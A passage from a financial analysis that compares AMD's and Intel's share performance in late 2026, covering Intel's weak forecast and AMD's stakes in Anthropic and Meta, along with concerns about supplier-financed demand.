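Intel is a better test because it sells the same kind of CPU to many of the same customers. Its data-center revenue rose nearly 80% in the third quarter, to $7.3 billion. Its shares then fell almost 30% on 30 October, their worst day in 52 years, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). *Intel Is Down 45% in October, Its Worst Month Ever* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they fell 45% over the month, the worst in the company's history.

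Intel's stock fell because the company forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the $17.1 billion analysts had expected. Intel blamed a weak PC market. MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) adds that expensive memory was putting off PC buyers and that companies had less money for laptops. Investors also doubted whether Intel could make enough chips to meet demand (Quasim, *Intel shares plunge 23% after weak forecast*, 2026).

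Intel sells more server CPUs than AMD, but the boom in server CPUs did not protect its value. At around $64, Intel's shares were back below their price in mid-April, when investors were first getting excited about agents and CPUs. AMD's shares were still almost 80% above their own mid-April price, even after falling about 12% that day, according to the prices shown with FinancialContent's *Why Intel (INTC) stock is trading lower today* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 5%.

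This doesn't refute Papermaster, since agents may have lifted both companies in the spring, before PCs and supply problems hurt Intel. But it means CPU demand can't explain why AMD kept its gains and Intel lost them. AMD has a large GPU business, while Intel has none of comparable size. AMD also seemed better supplied, as Su told analysts a few days later that it had secured the wafers, packaging, memory and other parts it needed to support its growth. Since Intel depends mainly on its own factories and AMD on TSMC's, part of AMD's advantage in the market may come from its choice of manufacturer.

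### Investing in customers

AMD has committed $5 billion to Anthropic and bought $1 billion of Meta's shares, Wheatley reports. Both companies are buying AMD's GPUs. Critics of such deals argue that a supplier can make demand look stronger than it is by giving customers money that they then spend on its products. The supplier's revenue and share price rise, and investors may not realize that some of that revenue is the supplier's own money.

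The amounts are modest for AMD. If Anthropic and Meta spent all $6 billion on AMD's chips in 2027, that would be less than a tenth of the $70 billion in data-center revenue that AMD was targeting for that year. Meta hardly needs the help, and it announced AMD's purchase only in late October, too late to have helped AMD first reach a $1 trillion valuation. The deals also provide little evidence about the CPU argument, because they accompany orders for GPUs.

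Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, told Xinhua that Huang's resignation was a "short-term death blow to the industry" because Nvidia would stop helping to finance its customers' purchases. If customers depend on that financing as much as he suggested, some of the orders behind AMD's valuation could also be at risk.

AMD doesn't seem to have answered the objection directly. Su came closest when she said that AMD knows which cloud data centers its GPUs are going to. That is a good answer to the suspicion that customers are hoarding chips, but it doesn't address where the money comes from.

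The investments also concentrate AMD's risk. If an AI company's revenue disappoints, it may cut its orders just as AMD's stake in it loses value. A company that can't pay for its data centers will buy fewer CPUs and GPUs, whatever the ratio between them. On 4 December, AMD's shares fell 8% after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months, at about $50 billion, and was almost 20% below its internal target. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) attributes the day's losses partly to doubts about whether AI is profitable.
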